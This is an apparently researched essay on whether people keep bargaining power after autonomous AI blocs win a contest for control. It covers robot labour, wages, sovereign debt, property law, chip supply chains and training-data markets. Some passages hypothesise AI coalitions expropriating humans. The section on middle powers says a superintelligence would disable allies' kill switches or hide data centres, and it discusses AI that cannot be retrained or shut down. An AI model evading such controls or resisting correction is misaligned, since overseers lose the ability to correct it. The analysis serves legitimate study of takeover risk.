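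Another estimate is for a hypothetical humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does any physical job as well as a person. Working day and night, it would do work worth $240,000 a year and pay for itself in five months. Including the cost of building new factories raises the payback time to one or two years, and assuming free AI labor lowers it to about one year. No such robot exists, and Lee doubts that anyone is close to building one. The robot would also have to last long enough to recover its cost, which it wouldn't if it wore out in a week.

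If the robots did work, their growth would speed up. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots, because experience makes things cheaper to build. If it doubled after every three, and the number of robots initially doubled in a year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the next three nine months. The number of robots would have grown 512-fold in five and a quarter years. Eventually it might double in days or weeks. Forethought bases that limit on fruit flies, whose populations can double in days, and rats, whose populations can double in about six weeks.

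### If the winner still needs workers

If a bloc wins before it becomes self-sufficient, it will still need line crews and miners until it can replace them. It has good reasons to do so quickly, since human workers can strike or demand a say in its decisions.

If one bloc won in 2030, Cotra would expect the winner to become self-sufficient by about 2036, or earlier. On Lee's median forecast, the winner would need people until about 2076. A winner that controlled the whole economy might be quicker than today's companies, because it could put far more resources into robots. It could also be slower if the war had destroyed chip factories and killed the people who knew how to run them.

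People would have the most bargaining power at the start of the interval, when the coalition needed the most workers. Using that power only to raise pay would be a mistake, because wages end with the job. Workers could instead demand land or a veto over new robot factories, though they would have to enforce the veto while the coalition still needed them. The coalition would probably first automate the jobs in which a few people could stop production, such as those in power station control rooms. The remaining workers might still be useful but have little power, because each could interrupt only a small part of production.

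If a bloc becomes self-sufficient before it wins, it will no longer have an ongoing need for human labor. People might still find work as soldiers or saboteurs, but a bloc with robots that could run mines would probably also have robots that could fight. Each bloc would have reason to pursue self-sufficiency during the contest, since its rival could bribe or kill its human workers.

It is hard to say whether a bloc would automate physical labor before or after winning. Forethought expects physical automation to come after a rapid improvement in AI's thinking and to go more slowly. A bloc could therefore become very good at hacking, planning and persuasion, and might win, while people still ran its power plants. This is more likely if the contest ends in a merger, because neither side needs an army of robots to merge.

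But Forethought also warns that a country that leads in robotics could quickly gain a decisive military advantage. The winning bloc might then win because it no longer needs people. A long, even contest, like a truce, would also give both sides time to automate, so the rivalry itself could make human labor less valuable.

### What a worker could still earn

The economist Noah Smith has argued that comparative advantage could leave people with plenty of well-paid jobs even after robots can do every kind of work. Comparative advantage means that it can make sense to hire someone who is worse than you at a task if your time is worth more elsewhere. Suppose a robot can earn a coalition $1,000 an hour building chip factories or $100 an hour fixing power lines, and a human repairer works at half the robot's speed. A coalition short of robots would leave the repairs to people, because every hour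 a robot spent on a power line would cost it $900.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Wont be Missed*, calculates how much such a worker could earn in the long run, once AI could do all economically valuable work and computing power kept growing. Wages would have a ceiling:

highest wage = computing needed to replace the worker × what that computing could earn elsewhere

For physical work, Restrepo counts energy as well as computing. In the example, a robot could do an hour of the repairer's work in half an hour. Using the robot for repairs would cost the coalition $500 of factory building, so the coalition would never pay the repairer more than $500 an hour, however badly it needed electricity. Without robots, the only limit on the repairer's pay would be what the electricity was worth.

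Restrepo shows that people can't remain the only ones doing what he calls bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing. His examples include energy, infrastructure, logistics and policing. If only people repaired power lines, a growing number of data centers would depend on a fixed number of repairers. AI would eventually have to do repairs too, though people could still work alongside it. A common version of the comparative-advantage argument, in which AI takes some kinds of work and people take the rest, therefore can't hold indefinitely for bottleneck work.

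Other work could stay entirely human because the economy can grow without more of it. Restrepo's examples include crafts, live performance and fine dining. But those jobs depend on customers, and an autonomous coalition may not want such services.

In this model, people keep their jobs but lose nearly all their leverage. Restrepo writes that if half the population stopped working, nobody would notice. Human labor's share of total income falls toward zero as computing grows, though this could take a long time. According to figures he cites, the world's computers can perform 10^21 operations per second and a single human brain can perform between 10^16 and 10^18, so eight billion brains still have at least 80,000 times the computers' capacity. He also cites a possible 10^54 operations per second in the distant future, when human brains would add practically nothing.

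Wages could rise above the ceiling for a while before AI can do everything. If computing is plentiful but nobody has worked out how to automate a particular job, the people who do it can become extremely valuable. Their pay drops suddenly once the job is automated. Restrepo says that luck determines who gets this premium. Line crews, for example, would benefit greatly if a coalition won the contest while robots still couldn't work on power lines.

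Smith's argument depends on a shortage of AI. Critics reply that a coalition can copy software instantly and build more robots, which would take over the most valuable jobs first and then less valuable ones. If an extra hour of robot time were worth only $60, the repairer's maximum pay would drop from $500 to $30. For now, this reply is stronger for office work than for repairs, because each robot body has to be built separately.

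In Restrepo's model, copying alone doesn't make workers poorer as a group. The value of computing falls but levels off above zero, and total wages end up higher than before AI. He reasons that people could always set up a zone without AI and earn there what they earned before. A competitive economy with AI must therefore pay them at least as much in total, although some workers would earn less.

Restrepo says this argument can fail if AI and workers need the same finite resource. Suppose the land and energy that support one human repairer could instead run two robots, each as good at repairs as she is. A coalition that kept her would have one repairer instead of two. People in a zone without AI would face the same problem, because they would have to outbid anyone who wanted the land for robots, and a victorious coalition might take it without paying.

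This makes the efficiency of robots important. A human body runs on about 100 watts and heals its own cuts, though growing a person's food and heating a home take much more energy. If Lee is right that robots will need expensive repairs for a long time, human workers could remain cheaper for decades. Once robots are better, comparative advantage protects people only if the coalition has energy and land to spare or lets people keep their own energy and land.

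### Many workers and few jobs

A small market already exists in which AI systems are supposed to hire people. On the website RentAHuman, AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, can hire people for jobs such as collecting packages. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, the site opened on February 1, 2026, and soon had nearly 600,000 registered workers. RentAHuman now advertises more than 787,000 profiles.

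Demand has been much smaller. In the site's first days, The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reported 81,000 registered workers and about 80 active AI agents. Wilkins's *Job Board for AI Agents Immediately Overrun With Humans Desperate for Work* describes how people then began to fill the board meant for agents' tasks with advertisements for themselves. They included a Swiss architect and someone who offered to do anything.

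Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected every public listing on February 20, when the site claimed to have 539,000 workers. The 303 listings had places for 12,049 people and had attracted 50,953 applications, about four for each place. Only 295 places seem to have been filled, though the paper is inconsistent about this figure. The median pay was $25 per worker. Software had posted 99 of the listings through the site's automated channels, possibly on a person's instructions. The site marked 91.7 percent of the tasks as possible to do remotely, so much of this demand wasn't for physical labor.

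By May 31, there was more physical work but still little sign of AI customers. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 genuine task listings from RentAHuman and a competitor. Nearly half required physical action, but requesters had already cancelled 404 of the 779. Only 72 listings, from 20 displayed names, had a label linking the requester to an agent or bot, and the labels were unverified. The competitor had one listing, and another rival site had none.

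These workers are in the same position as the two identical repair crews, except that hundreds of thousands of people could undercut each other. But registration is easy, and many people probably signed up out of curiosity, so the number of serious workers is much lower than the site's totals.

Today's market is also a poor guide to the future price of skilled labor. The electricians who keep data centers running work for ordinary employers and have years of training, and very few people could replace them at short notice. But if AI could talk an untrained person through a repair by earpiece, many more people could compete for their jobs.

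## Money, chips and power plants

People who can't sell their labor might still live off what they own. A retired electrician with shares in a power company gets dividends whether or not anyone wants to hire her. While AI blocs are competing, they would want capital from people like her, and from the pension funds, companies and governments that own far more.

Some capital is physical, such as chips, data centers, land and power plants. The rest is financial claims, such as money, shares and loans, which are useful only because someone else will give goods or payments in return.

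AI developers now depend on outsiders for money and chips. They have raised large sums from investors to pay for computing, and most of their hardware comes from a few companies. Nvidia is the largest designer of AI chips, TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print their finest patterns.

### What the winner can simply take

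A gas-fired power plant is still valuable after one coalition wins, because it generates as much electricity as it did during the contest. But it generates just as much if the coalition drives its owners away. The coalition may need the people who run the plant, but that gives leverage only to those workers, not to the shareholders.

Handing over a power plant is therefore a one-off transfer, like handing over the hospital network's patient records. It is worse for the plant's owners in one respect, because they lose the plant, while the hospital network keeps a copy of its records.

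Chips are a partial exception, since they wear out and become obsolete. A coalition that seized every data center would still need replacement chips, so the owners of chip factories could bargain for longer than the owners of data centers. The factory owners could also wreck their machines before anyone captured them, whereas a landowner can't do much to stop an army from using her land.

A share in a data center company is worth something as long as the managers pay dividends or a court makes them respect shareholders' rights. If a coalition closes the court, the data center keeps running and the share becomes worthless. The managers can dilute the share instead of canceling it. If people own one share out of 100 and the company issues 9,900 new ones to its AI managers, the people's stake falls from 1 percent to 0.01 percent.

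Money is most useful to a bloc while it has to persuade people. A bloc with dollars can outbid its rival for electrical transformers because the seller can spend the dollars elsewhere. The winning bloc might still pay its remaining workers in money, but it could issue its own and wouldn't need anyone's savings.

### Why rulers repay their debts

Lenders to a bloc might hope that it will repay them out of its winnings. Governments have borrowed for wars for centuries, although no court could force them to repay. *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim* treats the power to break a commitment without answering to a higher authority as an essential part of sovereignty. A victorious bloc would have the same power.

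The best-known explanation of why governments repay anyway is that they want to borrow again. *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue* (Eaton and Gersovitz, 1981) describes a country whose income alternates between good and bad years. It borrows in each bad year and repays in the next good one. If it refuses to repay, it keeps the money but can't borrow in any later bad year. Lenders can safely lend until the gain from not repaying equals the loss from being unable to borrow again. That limit is higher for a country with worse bad years, because it needs the future loans more.

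A war is a very bad year for a bloc, one in which it would need to borrow. Suppose being able to borrow is worth 30 to a bloc in each war, and it expects two more wars. If we ignore the delay before those wars, access to loans is worth 2 × 30 = 60 to the bloc, so it would repay a debt of up to 60 to keep that access. If it expected only one more war, it would repay at most 30. A victorious coalition that expected no further war would repay nothing.

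Eaton and Gersovitz reach the same conclusion about a country that plans to borrow for a while and then never again. It keeps borrowing as long as new loans exceed repayments, then repudiates its debts. Lenders who foresee this never lend to it. Fast-growing countries may also have less reason to repay, since they don't expect to need more loans later. An AI coalition whose economy doubled every year would be an extreme case.

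Lenders can't fix this by charging higher interest, because a high rate can make up for the risk of default only if the borrower repays in some circumstances. If a coalition isn't going to pay, it makes no difference whether it promised 5 percent or 50.

In ordinary wars, lenders are often best off when the state that borrowed from them does well. *A Theory of War Finance* (Grossman and Han, 1991) starts from what has happened to lenders in the past. They face repudiation if the borrower loses, and may be only partly repaid if it avoids defeat but the war goes badly. People who lent to an AI bloc might lose their money even if it won completely, because it would then no longer need credit.

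Such loans could even make war more likely. A bloc that expects to repay nothing if it loses can fight partly at its lenders' expense, so it may demand more in negotiations than if it had to pay for the war itself.

A coalition without rivals might want to borrow for some other purpose, such as building power plants. But borrowed money has to buy something real, so people could be useful lenders only if they still owned steel, electricity or machines that the coalition wanted and couldn't just take. The prospect of future loans therefore protects people only if something else already protects their property.

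### What default costs governments today

Lenders don't shut out defaulters as completely as the simple model assumes. In *Beyond Market Exclusion*, Graf von Luckner and Horn (2025) studied 54,881 loans and bonds from private foreign lenders to public borrowers in 120 emerging and developing economies between 1970 and 2020. About two-thirds of the governments that defaulted got new credit from at least one such lender within a year, and the median wait was nine months. Earlier estimates of three to seven years came from national totals, which can hide a new loan if the country is repaying more to its old lenders.

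Default was still expensive. More than half of a government's private foreign lenders never lent to it again. New credit fell by 53 percent on average and by around 90 percent in the fourth year. It typically took more than a decade to recover. The governments that did get loans relied increasingly on lenders who specialize in troubled borrowers.

These results suggest that it would be hard to discipline an AI bloc by refusing to lend to it. Some people would probably lend anyway, as the specialists do now, so the rest would have to organize a boycott and maintain it. All these governments also wanted more credit, and none had defeated every rival.

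### Saving instead of borrowing

Even a coalition that expected another war might not need lenders, because it could save for the war in advance. Bulow and Rogoff (1989) show in *Sovereign Debt* that, under fairly general conditions, a reputation for repaying can't support lending to small countries. Lenders need direct sanctions, or ways to hurt a borrower that doesn't pay.

Suppose, for example, that a country borrows 100 in every bad year and repays 105 in the next good year. One good year, it doesn't repay. Instead, it invests 95.24 of the 105 at 5 percent interest and has 100 when the next bad year comes, the same amount it would have borrowed. It can spend the other 9.76 immediately, and it owes nothing in the next good year. It can do the same in every later good year, so it is better off without its lenders.

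This argument works only if a country in default has somewhere safe to save. Eaton and Gersovitz had already considered saving, but thought it would be hard for such a country because its creditors might seize any money it held abroad. It might be left with gold, which pays no interest. Much of the later disagreement about reputation was about whether a defaulter can still save at a good rate of return.

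A victorious coalition wouldn't need a foreign bank. It could save by storing fuel and spare chips or by building more robots and power plants than it currently needed, and creditors would need an army to seize any of these. Stored chips would lose value as they went out of date, but new power plants would produce electricity every day. The coalition wouldn't need to borrow if it expected peace, and it could prepare for a war without outside help.

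*A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt* lists three reasons, apart from a sense of moral obligation, why countries repay foreign lenders: the lenders may be able to take collateral, the country may want a good reputation, and the lenders may be able to impose sanctions. If concern for its reputation did not lead a bloc to repay, its lenders would need collateral or sanctions.

Human lenders could keep control of a chip factory that the bloc needed as collateral, and hand it over only as the bloc paid. They could also impose sanctions if it defaulted, such as refusing to trade with it. Eaton and Gersovitz expect lenders to allow more credit to countries that gain a great deal from trade, since losing it would hurt those countries badly. Both methods stop working once the bloc can make everything itself.

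Lending more wouldn't necessarily get people paid more either. *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt* argues that forgiving 10 or 20 percent of a heavily indebted country's debt would do little for the country, because it was never going to repay that part. Similarly, people who could force a coalition to pay them 100 would get about 100 whether it owed them 200 or 2,000.

### Living from what people own

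A more hopeful view is that a victorious coalition would keep property law for its own sake. Mohseni summarizes a 2009 argument by the economist Robin Hanson that a law all parties accept matters most, more than whether they share values. People could then live on retirement income from what they own, even if nobody wanted their labor.

People wouldn't need to own much. If they held 1 percent of an economy that grew a thousandfold, their share would be ten times the size of today's whole economy. Hanson's proposal also doesn't require AIs to be kind. Pensions don't require kindness either, since pensioners today depend on people who have never met them and mostly don't think about them.

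AIs would have selfish reasons to keep a law that protects every owner's property. If many AIs owned property, each would worry that others might take it, and such a law would let them invest without spending heavily on defense. If they took everything that humans owned, each AI would have to wonder whether its own property would be taken next, especially if newer models were about to make it obsolete. Similarly, younger people don't usually vote to confiscate the savings of people over 80, who have little physical power, partly because they expect to be old themselves.

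Stealing from humans might not be worthwhile for AIs. AIs that were much better than people at running businesses could become far richer than people through trade. They would then have a lot to lose if property law broke down, and what they could take would be small compared with what they already had.

This argument can be expressed in Mohseni's model. A self-sufficient AI that doesn't care about people can have a reason to leave them as well off as before only if γ, the fraction of its full output that it would lose in a conflict with them, is larger than x_h, the share of resources they need. Mohseni notes that institutions can protect a weak party by increasing what the strong one would lose in a conflict. If people need 2 percent of resources, and taking their property would make AIs so suspicious of each other that output fell by 5 percent, the AIs would lose less by leaving people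 alone. But if AIs could take human property without alarming each other, γ would be zero and the law would protect only AIs.

### Whether the law has to include humans

The selfish argument shows that AIs would want to protect property from one another, but not that they would have to protect humans' property too. They could agree to protect only AIs' property, and everyone would know who was covered. An AI might expect to become obsolete but not to become human, so it would have less reason to protect people's property than the young, who expect to grow old, have to protect pensioners'.

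Human societies have often denied outsiders property rights that they kept for their own members. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the US Supreme Court ruled that private buyers couldn't get valid title to land from Native nations. Settlers went on buying and selling land among themselves, and their own property law didn't collapse. During the First World War, the US government seized the American business of the German company Bayer and sold it to an American firm in 1918. Few American shareholders probably feared that the government would seize their own companies too.

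Still, the line could be hard to draw if human and AI property were mixed. For example, an AI might own half of a power company and a human pension fund the other half. If the fund's shares were confiscated, the AIs might fight over who gets them. An AI that had used human-owned shares as security for its loans would also lose if those shares became worthless. People would therefore be safer owning small parts of many things that AIs also owned than owning a few things by themselves.

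The selfish argument has some force if the contest ends in a merger of several AIs that remain separate and don't fully trust each other. If a single, tightly unified bloc wins, it faces no threat from other AIs and doesn't need a law to protect it. Hanson's hope therefore depends on some of the rivalry continuing after the victory, at least inside the winning coalition.

Mohseni's main objection is about who would enforce the law. While people have leverage, they can punish anyone who breaks the law. Once they lose that leverage, an AI would have to enforce it, and people would depend on how much that AI cared about them. Engineers could instead build respect for the law into every AI, but that would be a form of alignment. In both cases, the safety of people's property would depend on an AI's values, which is the problem the law was supposed to avoid.

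People's share of wealth could also shrink even if the law worked perfectly. Suppose people and AIs each own half of all capital, people spend all the income from theirs, and AIs reinvest so that their capital doubles every year. After ten years, people would own about 0.1 percent of the total. They would have as much capital as before and might be very comfortable. But AIs could outbid them for land and energy, so anyone who had to rent a home or buy electricity could struggle to afford it.

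### Which people would have leverage

Property law does little for the large part of humanity that owns nothing. Even among owners, only those who controlled something an AI couldn't get elsewhere would have leverage. For instance, a chip company's managers can shut down a factory, and so can the government whose soldiers guard it, but the members of a pension fund that owns shares in the company can't.

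Mohseni calculated what could happen if an elite making up 5 percent of the population controlled a chokepoint the AI depends on, such as computing and its supply chain. In this example, the AI has half the bargaining power, the elite has 35 percent and everyone else has 15 percent. If talks failed, the elite would lose 20 percent of the welfare it had before AI, and everyone else would lose 80 percent of theirs.

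The elite stays at least as well off as before AI until the AI's independence, θ, reaches about 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about people at all. For everyone else to stay as well off, the AI's care for them must already be at least 0.81 at θ = 0.5, when half the AI's output still depends on human cooperation, and at least 0.96 at θ = 0.9.

At θ = 0.5, care of 0.73 keeps the average person as well off as before but isn't enough for the 95 percent outside the elite, so an average would hide part of this problem. The gap between the groups is more informative than any one of these values, which depend on the model's units.

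The gap also depends on the assumptions that ordinary people have less bargaining power than the elite and would lose four times as large a share of their welfare in a conflict. When Mohseni gave ordinary people the elite's values for both, they needed no care at θ = 0.5. The first assumption is easy to defend, since most people can be replaced by someone else and a monopolist can't. The second is less obvious, because the people who control data centers might be the first targets.

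Everyone else would then depend on the elite for help. Mohseni points out that this is the alignment problem again, applied to people. States that depend little on taxes have tended to be less accountable to their citizens, and an elite living off a deal with an AI would not need taxes at all.

### Countries in the chip supply chain

A newsletter post from Forethought applies similar reasoning to countries in a proposal for "middle powers," mainly Britain, other European democracies, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. According to the post, US companies will probably develop superintelligence, after which the United States might produce about 99 percent of the world's output. But the United States isn't certain to get there before China or to win the industrial race that follows. Until that is settled, it needs allies, and several of them make chips or chipmaking equipment.

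In the first stage of the plan, these countries use that position to get the best AI systems on the same commercial terms as US companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. They could host data centers, or invest billions or even trillions of dollars in AI companies once those companies go public. They would also build factories, robots and solar panels.

Forethought hopes that countries outside the United States might stay rich because they have most of the factories, skilled workers, trusted brands and other things that AI needs to create economic value. If AI companies compete on price, much of the gain could go to whoever owns the factories and brands. This is a good argument for owning physical assets while AI developers are still competing, but it holds only if the owners can keep those assets and the leading country can't quickly build its own.

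The plan also requires the middle powers to threaten that, if the United States refused them access, they would sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Forethought admits that this is far outside what most politicians would consider today. Once the United States had beaten China, it would still find chips useful, but the threat to sell them to China would no longer work.

For that reason, the post suggests that allies demand kill switches that would let them destroy US data centers if the United States broke its promise. This would replace the threat to change sides with a threat to do damage, which could outlast the rivalry. But the switches would be hard to keep working, because a superintelligence would have every reason to disable them or to build data centers that the allies didn't know about.

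In the second stage, the middle powers use their remaining leverage to get superintelligence designed so that it refuses to help any country attack them or take away their sovereignty. The United States could still become much richer than everyone else. Forethought thinks the United States might accept this, since ruling its allies isn't an important goal for it and the middle powers would cooperate and leave its data centers alone in return.

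The promise would be hard to make permanent. The United States would have to be unable to retrain the AI, switch it off, replace it with a stronger one or send the army to destroy it. In effect, the country would be permanently handing military and political power to an AI, which Forethought says might seem insane to Americans. Other countries would also find it very hard to check that the arrangement was binding. Forethought therefore expects the handover to be gradual, if it happens at all, and urges the middle powers to start pushing for it now because their leverage shrinks as the United States pulls ahead.

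Forethought also lists reasons why the plan might be bad for the world. Having more countries that are strong could mean more wars, faster races to build dangerous technology and more difficulty in controlling biological weapons. Making governments aware of superintelligence could also make it arrive sooner.

The proposal describes states bargaining with another state, so it fits human-led blocs best. An autonomous AI bloc might want the same chips, but it would have no voters or history of alliances to appeal to. For either kind of bloc, the suppliers would have to act together. A reader of the post asks whether the middle powers would stay united or make separate deals with the United States. Separate deals would weaken the suppliers most where two countries make similar products, as South Korea and Taiwan do with advanced chips. The Netherlands would be harder to replace because only ASML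 sells the most advanced chipmaking machines, but a factory that already had them could keep making chips as long as someone could repair the machines.

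## Data and human knowledge

A chip factory can make only so many chips, so two blocs that want its output have to fight or bid for it. But the owner of data can give each bloc a copy and keep the original. This makes data easy to sell during a contest but hard to bargain with afterward, because the winner already has a copy.

### Five kinds of data

AI developers have already collected much of the public text people have written, including books, websites and computer code. This one-off transfer is mostly over. The text stays useful to a bloc whether or not it has rivals, but its writers can no longer withhold it. Rival blocs would probably all have it, so it wouldn't help any of them win.

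Expert demonstrations show an AI how to do a task well. A lawyer might write a model contract and list the points that any good contract should cover. Each demonstration is a one-off transfer, though developers keep buying new ones for tasks their systems still do badly. A bloc with a rival would pay extra to get them early, whereas a coalition with no rival could let its AI learn by trial and error. (Cotra and Lee's dispute about tacit knowledge is partly about how long experts would have anything left to teach.)

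Recordings of physical work are one-off transfers too. If a seamstress wears a camera on her head, robots can learn from the video long after she has left the factory. A coalition would want capable robots with or without a rival, so the recordings would still be valuable after one side won, but they also help to end the demand for her labor.

A preference judgment records which of two answers or products a person likes better. People's tastes change and new products appear, so buyers of these judgments keep needing new ones. Companies want them today mainly because they compete for human customers. An autonomous coalition with no customers might not care what people like, although human ratings can also help correct AI systems.

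Current information about people and places, such as whether a flood has closed a road or what a shop has on its shelves, goes out of date fastest. Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, a profile of the hiring site, includes in-store photos among the jobs the company says it has handled for AI agents. The buyer needs a new photo next week, so the work continues at least until someone installs a camera. Some current information, such as the position of a rival's drones, is worthless once the rival is gone.

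### What rivalry adds to the price

Information can be valuable to its owner without producing anything. A trader who learns early that a harvest will fail can buy grain cheaply and sell it later at a profit, but this adds no grain. Hirshleifer (1971) called this the distributive aspect of superior information, and this kind of value accounts for part of what a bloc would pay for data.

Suppose a dataset would add ten units of strength to either of the two evenly matched blocs in the earlier Tullock example. It is worth 23.8 to each bloc, whether or not the other has it. If one bloc buys it to get ahead, the other would pay up to the same amount to catch up, so the seller can collect up to 47.6. Once both have it, each bloc's chance of winning is still 50 percent. The seller loses this source of income when the contest ends.

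Some data sellers already supply competing AI developers. Mercor, a San Francisco company that hires experts to produce training data, works for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also wants Chinese AI developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

A data supplier's neutrality is worth paying for only if there are at least two sides, and a supplier that gets too close to one of them can lose business. Scale AI had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024 and supplied all the main AI developers. After Meta absorbed most of the company, several of Meta's competitors largely stopped using it because, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, they didn't want Meta to have access to the data they most wanted.

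### Why the seller has little leverage

The economist Kenneth Arrow explained in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that useful information is hard to sell partly because any buyer can reproduce it at little or no cost, and so can end the seller's monopoly. If a hospital network sells its patient records to one bloc, that bloc can resell them to another.

The other difficulty is that a buyer doesn't know before the sale what information is worth, and once he has it, he has no reason to pay. Arrow suggests that buyers may offer the average value of similar information. Suppose half of all hospital archives are worth 100 to a bloc and half are worth 20. A bloc that can't tell them apart would offer 60, so the better archives would sell for much less than they are worth. A hospital can show buyers a sample of its records, but that option isn't open to a geologist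 selling the location of a lithium deposit.

Arrow thought property rights could only partly protect information, because using it productively tends to reveal it. Employees also take what they know to other firms. Any legal protection for data would depend on courts that a winning coalition might control.

He also noted that the need for knowledge about production doesn't have to grow with output. A coalition with 1,000 power stations may need 1,000 repair crews, but it needs only one copy of the repair manual.

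This makes a data strike harder to organize than a labor strike. An electrician who breaks a strike supplies only their own labor, while a single hospital employee who leaks the records gives the coalition everything the whole network was withholding.

The hospital network could try to keep its records and sell only the answers to questions about them. But Arrow warns that an owner may be worse than others at exploiting what it knows. AI companies have also found that answers give away some of the knowledge behind them. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms of service. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* says these probably include other AI developers that train their models on its models' responses. Imitators don't always need the answers, either. Epoch AI points out that companies behind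 the frontier can learn what works from the leaders and skip much of the expensive experimentation.

### How much AI training still needs people

A few years ago, the main worry was that developers would run out of human text. The revised version of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecast that training sets would match the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. This could happen slightly earlier if developers overtrained their models, meaning that they used more text than is most efficient for a model's size.

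That period has now begun, but the leading developers publish so little about their training that outsiders can't easily tell whether they have reached the limit. Reaching it matters less than many people feared. Villalobos and colleagues themselves suggested that AI-written text, learning from other kinds of data and more efficient use of data might keep progress going.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI-written text has not replaced human text in pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of data. The report describes better data and post-training, the later stage that teaches particular skills, as more promising. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Its developers did this by removing duplicates and poor material and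 choosing the rest carefully.

AI-written text works well as training data for some purposes, and a small model can learn a lot from a larger one's answers. But if each model learns only from text written by the previous one, rare facts and phrasings gradually disappear and quality falls. Keeping the original human text in the training data largely prevents this. So AI still needs human writing, but it can keep using the copies it has.

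New human data now comes mostly from specialists. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the training-data business, attributes most recent improvements to techniques that use smaller datasets made by experts in fields such as programming and finance. It cites a rough estimate from investors and industry insiders that puts AI developers' 2025 spending on training data at more than $10 billion, nearly all of it by about five companies.

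Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it from developers of AI models. These figures come from a financial document obtained by The Information and summarized in Chinese in Qiezi's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic alone spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the same six months. That is almost ten times Mercor's revenue from all its customers, though Mercor has several large competitors.

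Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialized knowledge compounds as models become more capable. He was announcing a $750 million investment in the company at a $20 billion valuation, so he is hardly neutral. Even if he is right, the experts may not get most of the money. They now receive about two-thirds of Mercor's revenue, but the company expects its gross margin to reach 56 percent in 2030, which would leave them at most 44 percent.

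AI can also learn without human examples if a computer can check the results. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became better at Go than any human by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero to reason by rewarding correct answers to problems in mathematics and programming, without first giving it examples of worked solutions. But R1-Zero started from a model trained on vast amounts of human text.

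Developers are extending this method to office work. They build practice environments, such as a copy of a shopping website where an AI tries to place an order while software checks whether it succeeded. According to Qiezi, some researchers think these environments could replace human feedback in some areas, and Mercor has bought a company that designs them. People still do much of the building, and SemiAnalysis describes a lot of it as rote software engineering. AI may take over this work, since Claude models wrote 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. Experts will probably be needed longest for work that no program can check, such as judging whether a legal argument would persuade a court.

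### Filming people at work

Robots have no equivalent of the internet to learn from, so companies pay people to film themselves. Micro1, a Californian company, receives more than 160,000 hours of video a month from about 4,000 people in 71 countries. In *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* (Yang, 2026), a Micro1 vice president says robots will probably need "billions of hours." At Micro1's current pace, collecting a billion hours would take more than 500 years. The Chinese retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours, or 1 percent of a billion, in two years with the help of up to 600,000 people.

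Sellers of video have a reason to say that robots need a lot of it, but much smaller amounts already help. Nvidia trained its GR00T 2 robot model on more than 400,000 hours of first-person video, and its average progress on 72 tasks rose from 50 to 70 percent. Yi (2026), in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* ("Ten yuan an hour, she sold herself to the robots"), reports this result but adds that repetitive footage has limited value. Video also doesn't record touch or force, and robots' bodies don't move like human ones.

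An executive at a Singapore robotics company told The Business Times that at most five minutes of an hour's raw footage is usable. The article, *Why the robot data gold rush is on borrowed time*, suggests that the boom in robot data may not last. If robots become good enough to work in ordinary factories, they could also record their own successes and failures, including how hard they gripped.

The people in these videos have little bargaining power. The seamstress in Yi's article gets an extra 10 yuan (about $1.50) an hour for wearing a camera, while such data sells for 100 to 300 yuan an hour. Some of the difference pays for processing and unusable footage. Another Chinese company pays a base rate of 20 yuan for each valid hour but charges 19 to 39 yuan a day to rent the equipment, so a worker may earn nothing for her first hour or two each day.

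Some workers supply training data without knowing it. Shoba Kirubakaran earns $90 a month in an Indian textile factory. Her employer had told her to wear a camera three times, but she didn't know that the videos were for training robots until a reporter told her, according to NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026).

All this spending shows that new human data is worth buying, but not that AI would stop working without it. Data centers would soon start to lose power if every line crew went home, but if every expert stopped writing demonstrations, existing models would keep their capabilities and just improve more slowly. Slower improvement could be disastrous for a bloc whose rival was still improving, but a coalition with no rival could tolerate it.

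### What a winner would still want to know

The winning bloc could use sensors to measure the weather or look for ore. Learning what people wanted or planned would be harder, because people can keep quiet or lie.

If the coalition governed people or cared about them, it would need to know their wishes. Only people could supply this information, and they would have to keep supplying it because their wishes can change. A town might prefer a school now and a hospital once its residents are older. But this need would give people little bargaining power, since residents who refused to answer would be the ones to get the wrong building. It also wouldn't give a coalition a reason to start caring about people, because a coalition that neither cared about them nor needed their obedience would have no use for the information.

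If a coalition feared people, it would want to know their plans instead. East Germany's ruling party had no organized rival inside the country, yet in 1989 its secret police had about 90,000 employees and well over 150,000 informers in a population of about 16 million. Information about resistance can therefore stay valuable long after a victory. The informer may gain from supplying it, but other people lose, because the coalition can use it to take away their power to cause damage (γ in Mohseni's model).

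The coalition might not need many informers. The Indian Express' *Why workers that are helping teach AI robots their trade are worried* warns that the cameras now collecting data to train robots could also track workers' movements and idle time. The coalition could use such cameras to watch for signs of a strike without anyone's cooperation, which would lower the pay for informers.

### Keeping people because they are interesting

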